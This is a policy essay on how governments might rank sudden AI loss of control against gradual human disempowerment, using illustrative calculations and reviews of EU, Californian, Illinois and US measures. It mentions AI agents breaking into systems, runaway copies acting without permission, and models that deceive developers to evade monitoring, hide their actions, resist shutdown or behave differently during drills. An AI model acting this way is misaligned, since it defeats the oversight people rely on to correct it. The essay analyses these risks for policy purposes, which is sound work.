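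Even if Assadi is right, his scheme protects people's possessions and lives more than their influence. He accepts that people might do no work and live off what they own while AI systems grow richer. That would still be relative disempowerment. AI systems could also take people's wealth gradually. A tax of 3% a year on idle wealth might alarm nobody, but it would remove more than three-quarters of a fortune in fifty years if the owner spent the returns.

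Property rights for AI also undercut Davidson's case, which relies on people owning nearly all the capital. He would want a person to be the ultimate owner of any company run by AI systems, at least until there is strong evidence that those systems are deeply aligned. A government would therefore have to decide whether it is more worried about AI systems that own no property or ones that own a lot of it.

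### What people mean by "aligned"

Kulveit thinks the dispute is partly about what "aligned" means. He uses it for an AI that does what its developer wants and approves of, and settles conflicts between those wants in a way that isn't egregiously bad. He thinks everyone could lose influence to AI that is aligned in this sense. If "aligned" instead means doing what humanity would want after careful reflection, he agrees with Davidson that the convincing scenarios require misalignment or a concentration of power. For example, an assistant that flatters its user because flattery sells is aligned in the first sense but clearly not in the second.

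Davidson and Kulveit would still disagree if they settled on a definition of alignment. Davidson says he would worry less about gradual disempowerment than about power-seeking AI even if developers achieved only Kulveit's weaker kind of alignment. They also disagree about how much human control matters. Davidson compares people running a government alongside far more capable AI to a ten-year-old making big decisions, and thinks that refusing to hand control to well-aligned AI could be a grave mistake. Kulveit and colleagues still see danger in a good outcome if people can no longer change it.

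The rest is about facts that nobody knows yet: whether people's investments will keep pace with those of AI systems, whether companies will keep selling agents that tell users what they don't want to hear, whether leaders who get a warning will agree in time, and whether staying in charge has a one-time cost or a yearly one. The last is perhaps the easiest to start measuring, because firms already differ in how much they let agents do unsupervised. A few years of accounts would show whether the cautious firms fall behind once and then keep up, or fall further behind each year.

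## How can the three kinds of problem be ranked?

Governments have to divide their attention between sudden loss of control, gradual disempowerment and implementation problems before anyone knows whether loyal agents would protect people. To decide which problem should get the next unit of money or attention, a government needs to know how much risk that unit would remove, as well as how likely each catastrophe is. The same effort may remove less risk when spent on the more probable danger.

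### A formula and some invented numbers

Let p be the chance of a sudden loss of control, and q the chance of gradual disempowerment if people avoid the sudden loss. The chance that one of the two happens is

p + (1 − p)q

Mowshowitz's two phases have the same structure, since people who fail in the first never reach the second.

Suppose p is 10% and q is 20%. Both numbers are invented. The total is 10% + 90% × 20% = 28%, and gradual disempowerment accounts for 18 of those 28 points. A ministry has money for one of two projects:

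1. Work on sudden loss of control removes 2% of p, which falls from 10% to 9.8%. The total falls by 0.2 × 80% = 0.16 percentage points. (It doesn't fall by the full 0.2, because a fifth of the futures that escape a sudden loss go wrong gradually.)
2. Work on gradual disempowerment removes 0.5% of q, which falls from 20% to 19.9%. The total falls by 0.1 × 90% = 0.09 points.

The ministry should pay for the work on sudden loss of control, even though gradual disempowerment is the more likely catastrophe. It should fund the work on gradual disempowerment instead if that work would remove more than about 0.89% of q.

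The formula also weakens one of the usual arguments for dealing with sudden loss first, which is that every later reform depends on preventing it. Preventing sudden loss achieves less when the gradual danger is greater. If q were 75%, removing 2% of p would cut the total by only 0.05 points, because three-quarters of the futures saved from sudden loss would be lost gradually anyway.

### How much would the next project achieve?

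The share of a risk that a project removes matters as much as the risk's probability, and it's harder to estimate. In *A 15-year search for the world's most pressing problem*, Todd recommends looking for problems that are big, solvable and neglected, because an extra person can do the most good there.

Gradual disempowerment is more neglected than loss of control, which favours working on it. *How we rank the world’s most pressing problems (and why)*, by the career-advice non-profit 80,000 Hours, estimates that around 1,000 people work on AI alignment and control, and only tens on many other risks. If 50 people work on gradual disempowerment, ten more would enlarge that field by 20%, but would enlarge alignment and control by only 1%.

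Solvability counts against prioritising gradual disempowerment. 80,000 Hours' profile of the problem calls the best interventions unclear and mostly recommends further research. Ten people who don't know what to do may achieve little, even in a neglected field. But research can be worth funding even if it is unlikely to succeed. If a programme has a one-in-ten chance of finding a measure that removes a tenth of q, it removes 1% of q on average, which is just enough to reverse the ranking in the example.

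### When one danger affects the other

The formula still holds if the two risks are connected, because q refers only to futures that avoid a sudden loss. But the example assumed that each project leaves the other risk unchanged.

Suppose the work on sudden loss relies on AI systems to supervise other AI systems, and officials get out of practice as a result. If this raises q from 20% to 20.2%, the total rises slightly, to 28.02%, so the ministry's spending has made things worse. If the work instead makes personal agents more honest and lowers q to 19.8%, the gain more than doubles, to 0.34 percentage points.

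Work on the gradual danger can also help prevent a takeover, for example by keeping officials able to judge a developer's safety claims. If the second project removed 0.5% of p as well as 0.5% of q, it would cut the total by 0.13 points instead of 0.09. That is still less than 0.16, but the difference is too small to justify much confidence in the order.

The example also treated the two outcomes as equally bad. Suppose gradual disempowerment is only half as bad, perhaps because people live comfortably or have a good chance of regaining their influence. The second project would then have to remove 2% of q, instead of 0.89%, to rank first. If gradual disempowerment is a tenth as bad, the project would have to remove almost 11%.

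People disagree at least that much about how bad the outcome would be. 80,000 Hours' profile mentions futures that could look like a utopia, in which benevolent AI systems run society and people flourish. It also mentions futures in which AI systems without conscious experience gradually replace people, which would destroy most of what makes the future valuable. Two ministers could agree on p and q and still rank the dangers differently because they have different futures in mind.

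### Published rankings and personal estimates

80,000 Hours publishes a ranking that includes both dangers. In *Updates to our list of the world's most pressing problems* (2025), it announced that AI-enabled power grabs, in which a small group uses AI to gain extraordinary power, would go near the top. It listed gradual disempowerment among "emerging" issues, which it called more speculative for now. The version of the ranking in Small Wars Journal's *80,000 Hours' List of The Most Pressing World Problems* (2026) begins with power-seeking AI systems, followed by extreme power concentration and engineered pandemics.

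This ranking is meant to show people choosing a career where one more person would help most. A legislature has other tools and may rank the problems differently. 80,000 Hours is also fairly tentative about the order. It suggests that extra work on power grabs might matter more than extra work on AI takeover because so few people work on power grabs, and that some emerging issues could be the best choice for people particularly well placed to work on them.

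The order depends partly on how the problems are divided. If AI gradually deprives most citizens of influence while a few owners keep theirs, the result counts as extreme power concentration, which is second on the list. *New 80k problem profile extreme power concentration*, a post about that problem's profile, says it isn't yet well understood how much power grabs and gradual disempowerment each contribute to such concentration.

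Personal estimates differ even more. In the online discussion of the paper by Kulveit and colleagues, one commenter put something like gradual disempowerment, extreme power concentration or the loss of democracy at around 40%, and a direct takeover by scheming AI at roughly 10% after countermeasures. Davidson gave no absolute figures in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, but he guessed that all people losing influence to aligned AI is a tenth as likely as the other catastrophes. If p is 10%, that would make q about 1%.

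The table applies the same two projects to each set of estimates.

| Estimates | Removing 2% of p cuts the total by | Removing 0.5% of q cuts the total by | Share of q to remove before the order flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented example (p = 10%, q = 20%) | 0.16 points | 0.09 points | 0.89% |
| Commenter (p = 10%, q = 40%) | 0.12 points | 0.18 points | 0.33% |
| Based on Davidson's ratio (p = 10%, q = 1%) | 0.20 points | 0.0045 points | 22% |

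The money should fund work on gradual disempowerment if the commenter's estimates are right. But by Davidson's estimates, that work would have to remove more than a fifth of the risk to rank first, which is a lot to expect of one project.

Much of the gap arises because they estimated different things. The commenter's 40% includes futures in which a few people keep power, while Davidson counts those separately and takes them seriously. A government that wants ordinary citizens to keep their influence should probably include those futures in q, which would bring its ranking much closer to the commenter's.

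### Which chance to act disappears first?

A project with a smaller gain should sometimes come first because it can't wait. Suppose a team can complete one project a year. Its work on sudden loss of control helps only if done this year, while its work on gradual disempowerment helps at any time in the next three years. The team should start with sudden loss, even if the gradual project would achieve ten times as much, because that order lets it complete both in time. If the deadlines were reversed, the gradual project should come first.

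Davidson thinks the sudden danger has to be dealt with sooner, since people can watch a gradual problem develop and respond to it later. But the last chance to act can pass long before the harm is obvious. Mowshowitz quotes the researcher David Dalrymple (Davidad), who expected human extinction to be 10 to 20 years away because robotics is difficult. But Dalrymple thought humans could irrecoverably lose control in only 1 to 5 years, through economic competition or psychological influence. Mowshowitz found this plausible and didn't rule out that the point of no return had already passed.

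These are guesses that nobody can check against a visible event, but they show that "gradual" needn't mean slow by a government's standards. Benjamin Todd, summarising the paper by Kulveit and colleagues, thought the process could take 5 to 10 years. California took almost nine years to redesign one electricity market.

People might also see the deadline and let it pass. In reply to Davidson, a co-author of the paper imagined leaders who accept a deal in which they stay rich and powerful for a hundred years and then their AI does as it pleases. Each leader who accepts gains an advantage in the meantime, which pressures the others to accept too. Leaders who would rather cooperate must also agree on how to divide the benefits, and no division is obviously correct. Davidson still expects truthful AI advisers and the self-interest of a small number of leaders to be enough.

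### The value of being able to change course

A government that doesn't know the deadline can try to keep its options open. In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher analysed decisions such as whether to build on wild land. A developer who waits can still build next year, but one who builds now can't restore the wilderness if people later discover that they valued it more. So when people expect to learn more, it's worth giving up some profit to avoid an irreversible step, even if that step looks good on average. Economists call the benefit of keeping the choice open "option value".

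Suppose the road-pricing city considers letting the pricing model set every fee. There is an 80% chance that the model will prove good, with a gain of 10 million, and a 20% chance that it will prove bad, with a loss of 25 million. The council can adopt it in two ways:

- If it also dismisses the staff who can calculate fees, it is stuck with the model. It can expect 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 25 = 3 million.
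- If it keeps the staff, at a cost of 3 million, it can drop the model as soon as the fault appears, before the loss occurs. It can expect 0.8 × 10 − 3 = 5 million.

Keeping the staff is the better choice, although four times out of five the city won't need them. If they cost more than 5 million, it would be better to let them go. Keeping them would also be a waste of money if nobody would notice that the model was bad, because the city wouldn't know when to use them.

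This argument favours steps that keep both options available, such as adopting the model while keeping the staff. It doesn't always favour caution about AI. A broad ban can also be hard to reverse once an industry has moved abroad, and the deaths caused by delaying a useful medical system can't be reversed at all.

Scholars of technology call the difficulty of choosing when to act Collingridge's dilemma. David Collingridge wrote in 1980 that people can change a technology easily while it is new, but don't yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, so much depends on it that changing it is slow and expensive.

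This dilemma affects the three kinds of problem differently. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the council has a 20% chance of knowing the right remedy in the first year, 60% in the fourth and 90% in the eighth. If drivers' right to the streets expires regularly, the council's chance of being able to change it might stay at 90%. Its chance of both knowing the remedy and being able to use it then rises from 18% to 54% to 81%, so the council benefits from waiting.

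If the council is losing its staff, its ability to act might fall from 90% in the first year to 60% in the fourth and 10% in the eighth. The combined chance is then 18%, 36% and 9%, so the council should learn for a few years and then act. Waiting for near certainty would be a serious mistake. With a sudden loss of control, the ability to act may drop to nothing overnight, on a date nobody knows, so the council can't plan to act in year four. Collingridge recommended choosing technologies and policies that people can correct later, and Arrow and Fisher's work leads to a similar conclusion.

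### Which problems can safely wait?

The history of electricity markets, permits and water rights suggested four conditions for safe delay. Here is how the three kinds of problem meet them:

| Condition | Ordinary implementation problem | Sudden loss of control | Gradual disempowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
| People can see the failure | Usually, from prices or complaints | Perhaps only when it's too late | Only if somebody tests for it, since services may be improving |
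| The damage has a limit | Often, especially if the rule expires | No | Not clearly |
| Those harmed can still change the rule | Usually | No | Yes at first, then only on paper |
| Repair is faster than harm | Often | No | At first |

The column for sudden loss describes the catastrophic form. The breakouts of 2026 did less harm because people could still stop them.

Gradual disempowerment is unusual because it can meet most of the conditions at first and later stop meeting them. This happens to the road-pricing council between the first year and the eighth, though no single decision in between looks dangerous. A government could therefore have good reasons to postpone the problem this year that no longer hold three years later. It would need to set a date to check again while it still has people who can do so.

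Postponing a question about rights is risky if the first holders gain the power to block reform. Suppose delivery firms earn 4 million in the first year from their right to use the streets, and their earnings grow by 30% a year. They spend a tenth of this money on lobbying to keep the right, while a residents' association has 1 million a year to spend against them. The firms' lobbying budget starts at 0.4 million and overtakes the residents' in the fifth year, when it reaches 1.14 million. The residents can therefore outspend the firms if the right comes up for renewal after three years, but not if it comes up after six. Money isn't the same as votes, though, and angry residents sometimes beat a much richer opponent.

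A veto protects those who benefit from the current rules even faster than lobbying money does. Each state on the Colorado River can block a new division of the water, so the original holders were well protected from the start. The delivery firms would have similar protection if the council gave them a seat on the committee that approves changes to the pricing rules.

AI systems could hold rights of this kind too. In his notes, Davidson raises the case of companies run entirely by AI that can legally own property, make profits and lobby the state. Whether to permit them is a question about assigning rights, but it can't wait the way questions about parking fees or noise curfews can. Once such companies are rich, they can take part in every later debate about whether they should exist, so a legislature that wrongly permits them may create opponents who prevent it from correcting the mistake.

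The council can sort its list by imagining that each rule has succeeded more than its supporters hoped, then asking whether the people it harms could still change it. If so, the question about that rule can probably wait; otherwise it belongs with gradual disempowerment, even if it looks like a technical detail.

### When short-sighted policy is part of the danger

So far the ranking has treated attention as something that governments spend on problems. Sahoo (2026), in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, argues that spending it badly is itself a cause of gradual disempowerment. Sahoo describes a cycle:

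1. AI systems that compete for attention make dramatic events look more urgent than slow, structural ones.
2. Institutions move money and analysts from prevention to the latest crisis, and specialists in long-term risks leave.
3. With fewer people able to think a problem through, institutions leave more decisions to AI, and human judgment begins to look like an expensive delay.
4. The AI systems go on pursuing the values people gave them at the start. When people's values change, nobody has the skill or standing to revise the systems.

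Sahoo puts part of this into an equation for an institution's capacity to question and change what AI recommends:

next year's capacity = this year's capacity × (1 − 0.08 × D − 0.09 if nobody uses it)

D is the share of decisions that AI makes without human deliberation. If the council delegates everything and nobody practises, it loses 17% of its remaining capacity each year and has about 23% left after eight years. If it delegates half of its decisions and the staff keep practising, it has about 72% left. In Sahoo's simulations, an institution passes the point of no return after 15 to 20 years in the middle case, and after 8 to 50 years under other assumptions. Procedures for contesting AI decisions delay that point but don't prevent it.

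The simulations are weak evidence that the decline is irreversible, because the equation has no term that lets capacity grow. Any lasting delegation therefore eventually drives capacity towards zero. Sahoo finds a point of no return in every scenario and treats this as a sign that the result is robust, but the equation rules out recovery in all of them. It can't represent, for example, a council that rebuilds its capacity by hiring and training new people.

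The historical test has a problem too. Sahoo reports that American federal spending on prevention fell from $150 billion in 2007 to $92 billion in 2024, and that its share of all federal spending fell from about 86% to 52%. The government spent about $2.7 trillion in 2007, so $150 billion would have been nearer 5%. Spending on prevention could still have fallen, but the percentages can't be shares of all federal spending. Sahoo acknowledges that the case covers only one country and that the values in the equation are uncertain.

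The first half of the cycle is plausible without the simulations. A minister has something to respond to immediately when an AI agent breaks into a company, but not when a council has stopped checking its pricing model. If the ministry moves the few analysts who work on slow problems to each new incident, it ranks gradual disempowerment last without deciding to. After several years, it may have nobody left who could point out that the ranking was wrong.

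## Which policies address each risk, and do they conflict?

Lawmakers have already ranked the two risks, mostly without comparing them. The ranking shows in how they define the risks that AI companies must manage and in which duties take effect first.

| Measure | Binding? | Status in December 2026 | Closer to which danger? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | No, but it is one way to meet binding duties | In use since 2025 | Sudden loss of control |
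| California SB 53 | Yes | In force since January 2026 | Sudden loss of control |
| White House accord | No | Signed in September 2026, first deadlines on December 31 | Sudden loss of control |
| Illinois SB 315 | Yes | Starts January 1, 2027, with audits from 2028 | Sudden loss of control |
| California SB 947 | Yes | Starts July 1, 2027 | Gradual disempowerment |
| EU human-oversight duties for high-risk systems | Yes | Postponed to December 2027 and August 2028 | Gradual disempowerment |

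### What the laws count as a catastrophe

The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, a copy of the EU code's rules for the most capable models, lists four risks that every company under the code must assess: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, large cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Concentration of power appears only in a longer list of examples that companies can use to identify further risks. A company could therefore add gradual disempowerment to its assessment. But the code covers only risks specific to the most advanced capabilities, and a company could argue that the road-pricing council declined through eight years of using fairly ordinary software.

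California's SB 53 excludes gradual disempowerment more clearly. According to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the law in a database of AI legislation, a risk is catastrophic if a model could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in "a single incident". In that incident, the model must help to make a weapon of mass destruction, commit a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evade the control of its developer or user. Suppose 10,000 councils each lose $200,000 because people have stopped checking a pricing model. The losses total $2 billion, but they didn't occur in a single incident, and the model didn't evade anyone's control.

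The law also requires a state department to review the definitions of covered models and developers every year, but it doesn't require a review of the definition of "catastrophic risk".

Even for sudden loss of control, the threshold is high. Developers have to report a loss of control under that heading only if it causes death or bodily injury, and the Hugging Face break-in injured nobody. (A model that deceives its developer to get round monitoring can count under another heading, if this shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.)

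Illinois's definition is virtually identical to those of California and New York, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a law firm's summary. Illinois adds a yearly independent audit, which Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) describes as a first. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The audit duty applies only to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, so a $3 million penalty is less than 0.6% of their yearly revenue.

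An early version of the bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, bars the auditor and the developer from having a financial interest in each other and bars the developer from making payment depend on the result. The auditor mainly checks whether the developer has followed the law's procedures and its own safety framework. An auditor can therefore confirm that a developer followed its framework even if the framework is too weak.

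The White House accord has similar priorities. President Trump and six AI companies signed the voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight in late September, according to Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026). On December 3 the companies agreed with the administration to hire an external auditor by the end of the year and to have minimum standards for internal controls by January 31, 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They will also announce how they plan to keep models from accessing computer systems "in unexpected ways". None of these milestones concerns whether the companies' customers could still work without the models.

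The US government is considering making the accord legally binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026). In *Schellman CEO*, Desai (2026) sees a "giant loophole" in the accord and asks who will audit the auditors. The question is fair, though she has an interest in the answer because her company sells AI audits.

Companies' own tests have the same emphasis. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* notes that leading developers typically assess whether their models could enable weapons, cyberattacks or a sudden loss of control. One practical reason is that a developer can test before release whether a model can break into a server, but no laboratory test can show whether a council will still be checking the model's work in eight years.

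### Laws that keep a person in the decision

The EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems come closer to addressing gradual disempowerment. These systems include many used in hiring, lending, asylum cases and courts. Developers must design them so that a person can understand the output, disregard it and stop the system. Organisations that use them must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The Act also mentions automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's answer too much.

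These duties were supposed to start applying in August 2026. Most now start on December 2, 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products, such as toys, on August 2, 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The official reason was that technical standards weren't ready, so the delay doesn't show that anybody chose to prioritize one danger over the other. Still, the rules most relevant to gradual disempowerment arrive last. They might not cover the road-pricing model anyway, because the Act's entry on road traffic applies to safety components, not fees.

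California's SB 947, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on September 30, 2026, forbids employers to rely solely on software when they fire or discipline somebody. If they rely on it "primarily", a person has to corroborate the result using the underlying data or other evidence, such as personnel files or interviews. The employer can't use a result that this person finds inaccurate, incomplete or misleading. The National Law Review's *California's 'No Robo Bosses Act'* (2026) points out that the law doesn't define "primarily relies". An employer can therefore try to avoid the check by claiming that the software was only one of several factors.

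The senator who introduced California's "robo boss" law was worried about software firing workers by mistake, according to ITPro's *California bans firing by 'robo boss'* (2026). But the law may also help to preserve human judgment, because an employer needs somebody who can still assess an employee's work. It covers little else that managers do. A broader bill also covered hiring, promotions and job assignments, according to The National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace* (2026). Governor Newsom vetoed that bill in 2025, objecting that it imposed "unfocused notification requirements" on businesses using even the most innocuous tools, according to Mondaq's *California Governor Vetoes Bill That Would Have Required Employers To Provide Notice* (2025). So an employer can let software choose whom to hire and promote, and after some years the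 software may have picked the people who corroborate its decisions.

### What could governments do about gradual disempowerment?

Kulveit and colleagues propose several kinds of remedy, while conceding that they have no full plan.

Statistical offices could start measuring gradual disempowerment by tracking AI's share of national output and how much money AI systems spend without supervision. From January 2027, another new California law, SB 951, will require employers who carry out a mass layoff wholly or substantially because of automation to say so at the top of the layoff notice and list the functions they are automating. The state will publish summaries.

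Employers may blame a weak economy instead. The notices will also leave out much of the change that Brynjolfsson and colleagues found, because employers there mostly hired fewer beginners, and employers don't have to report jobs they never fill. Indicators can also become unreliable once people are judged by them. For example, if a ministry rewards officials for overriding their software, they can override it at random.

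Legislatures could limit AI by requiring human oversight of critical decisions, keeping AI out of some fields altogether, or forbidding AI systems to own assets. Kulveit and colleagues warn that the more value such a limit sacrifices, the more people gain by evading it. Suppose a law requires a person to check each of a lender's 10,000 yearly decisions, at a cost of $30 per check, or $300,000 a year. If inspectors catch an offender one year in ten, the fine has to exceed $3 million before obeying the law is cheaper. If the delay later costs another $70 per decision in lost business, the fine has to exceed $10 million. Enforcement has to become harsher as AI improves, which is why Kulveit and colleagues regard limits mostly as stopgaps.

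Companies can also deliberately slow themselves down. CBS News reports that Hugging Face researcher Margaret Mitchell recommends "strategic friction", in which a process stops at planned points until a person has dealt with it. Software companies usually try to remove such interruptions, so a customer may well switch to a product without them. Mitchell has also warned that too many stops can wear down people's attention.

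Parliaments, councils and courts could strengthen people's influence as well as restrict AI's. One proposal is to require AI systems to produce work that people can understand, in fields such as law. The road-pricing council could refuse any formula that a clerk can't work out by hand, though its traffic forecasts would probably be worse.

Kulveit and colleagues also want faster and more representative democratic procedures, but they doubt that more direct democracy would necessarily help, because it could expose the state to harmful shifts in culture. Speed is also a risk, because most of AI's effect on attitudes faded within months in the persuasion experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues. A city that let residents vote on a fee the day after an AI-driven campaign would count many opinions that wouldn't last. It could hold two votes six months apart and adopt only what passes both, but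 it would lose most of the speed.

The last remedy is for parliaments to tax the revenue from AI, give some of it to citizens and use the rest to subsidise human work in important fields. This can leave people dependent on the state. Alaska, for example, has paid its residents a yearly dividend from its oil fund since 1982. In 2016 the governor cut the payment by about half, and the state's supreme court upheld the cut. Voters still had some influence, since his successor campaigned on restoring the payment, but the state has mostly paid less than the old formula would give.

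Shares might be safer than a yearly payment, because an owner has a legal claim that doesn't depend on the next budget. But people can sell shares. Russia gave its citizens vouchers for state-owned companies in 1992, and many sold theirs cheaply because they needed cash or didn't know what the vouchers were worth. A small group ended up with much of the country's industry. A government could forbid people to sell, as Davidson's proposal for compulsory investment would, but it would also have to make sure that small shareholders have a say, since a resident with one share in a delivery firm gets a dividend but very little influence over delivery trucks.

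All these remedies leave open a question for researchers and their funders, which is what kind of society to aim for. Kulveit and colleagues say that nobody has a convincing picture of a society that uses very capable AI throughout and in which people still have meaningful influence. Without one, a government can measure and slow a decline in human influence, but it can't say what it is trying to achieve.

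### Are a few developers safer than many?

The most obvious way to prevent a sudden loss of control is to let fewer organisations build dangerous systems. A government could require a licence, or put all the most advanced work into one supervised project. Either policy would leave fewer places where something can go wrong and fewer developers racing each other. A single project would also give enormous power to whoever runs it.

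Suppose ten companies develop the most capable systems, and each has a 1% chance of irreversibly losing control of one. If the risks are independent, the chance that at least one company loses control is 9.6%. Licensing only one developer lowers it to 1%. But that developer's leaders would have no rival with a comparable system, and if there is a 10% chance that they use theirs to seize power, the chance of either outcome is 10.9%, slightly higher than with ten companies.

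Three licensed developers might be safer than either one or ten. If they watch each other well enough to reduce the chance of a power grab to 3%, the total risk comes to 5.9%. All these numbers are invented. Ten competing developers might each be more careless than a single developer would be, which would strengthen the case for licensing. A government that considers only loss of control would choose the single developer in every version.

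Current laws mostly avoid this conflict because they require developers to disclose information but don't restrict who may build AI. California and Illinois apply their heaviest duties to companies that train very large models and earn more than $500 million a year, and the experts who led the drafting of the EU code assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would be covered by its strictest part. The early version of the Illinois bill also requires large developers to file a disclosure statement and pay a fee before operating in the state, which is closer to registration than to a licence that requires passing a test.

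A licensing agency would need much better safeguards against the government. SB 53 excludes "lawful activity of the federal government" from its definition of catastrophic risk, which may be sensible for a state law, but a national licensing scheme would need rules for that activity. The agency also couldn't know which uses of AI are valuable to people it has never met, a problem Krier sees in all central planning.

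### What if everyone has their own?

Spreading AI widely has the opposite effects. People who run capable agents on their own computers don't depend on a company that might secretly steer the agents or switch them off. If millions of people have such agents, one group will find it harder to dominate the rest. But once a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, it can't get them back. The EU code accounts for this by ending a company's duty to keep a model secure once it has published the weights or securely deleted them, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer*.

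Wide distribution of AI can also speed up delegation to it. If 50,000 residents' agents each send the council an objection every week, its staff can't read them all, so the council uses AI to sort them and perhaps to answer them. Software then handles both sides of the exchange, and the residents may together have less influence than before, even though each has gained a tool.

A city could reduce this conflict by deciding separately who may use an agent, who may copy it and who may stop it. For example, five competing companies could run the residents' agents on company computers. Almost everyone could use an agent, residents who distrust their provider could switch, and each company could stop its own system if something went wrong. Residents would give up some independence, because a provider could still read what their agent knows or turn it off. Having five providers would be better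 than having one, but residents would still need legal protection from all of them.

If the council no longer trusts an agent, it can also withdraw the agent's permissions without deleting it, and refuse its bids and payments. That would be enough to deal with most bad fees and unfair deals. It would not stop the logistics firm's runaway copies, because they operate without permission.

### Measures that help against both

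Slowing AI development could give people more time to deal with either danger. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for this in a September 2026 essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. The news agency ANI's report *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026) lists the three steps he proposed: outside evaluators who work inside AI companies, coordination between companies on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to the first step alone, and Altman, who leads OpenAI, promised to match it. The other two need rivals and governments to agree.

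President Trump objected that the United States can't let China take the lead, and dismissed claims that AI could take over the world, according to *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026), a report by the Russian state news agency Sputnik. The strength of the China objection depends on the length of the delay. If Chinese companies are 6 to 12 months behind, as Amodei estimates, the delay of at least six weeks that Anthropic has announced would use up about an eighth to a quarter of the lead. A year's pause would use up all of it, unless China slowed down too. To verify that both had slowed down, each country would have to let the other inspect its data centres, which might reveal military or commercial secrets.

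Companies that already lead stand to gain from a slower race, and an agreement between them to hold back products may break competition law. Slower training by itself also does little about gradual disempowerment, because a council can replace its last competent clerk with a model that already exists.

Slowing deployment, when organisations put AI to use, matters more for reducing the risk of gradual disempowerment. Suppose the road-pricing city has ten districts and lets AI take over setting the fees in one more each year. After three years, staff still set the fees in seven districts, so they stay in practice, and the council can compare traffic in districts with and without AI. If the model misbehaves, only three districts are directly affected. However, the last district waits ten years for a system that may well be better, and some of its residents will reasonably complain.

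Outside evaluation can address both risks if it covers the organizations that use AI as well as the companies that build it. An expert inside an AI company can check whether a model hides its actions or resists being shut down, but she won't see that officials at a government ministry have stopped reading the model's reports. A national audit office could test the officials by sending them a few files with deliberate mistakes and counting how many they catch. Airports test screeners in a similar way, by showing fake images of weapons on their scanners. The same method works for testing software that monitors AI agents. But evaluators can lose their skills too, and may need to be tested themselves if they leave most of the work to AI.

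Organisations also have to practise taking decisions back. If the city switched off every pricing agent for one day a year, it would test its staff's skills, much as a month without the pricing model would. The test would also show whether the agents stop when switched off, which matters for a sudden loss of control. The US Naval Academy stopped requiring its students to learn to navigate by the stars in the late 1990s and resumed teaching it in 2015, partly because an enemy might hack GPS. The academy could resume easily because other people still had the skill.

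A drill doesn't prove that an emergency would go the same way. Staff can prepare for an announced date, and an agent that recognises a drill may obey an order it would otherwise evade. If the drill goes badly, the city has a day of terrible traffic, and the council will be tempted to cancel the next one.
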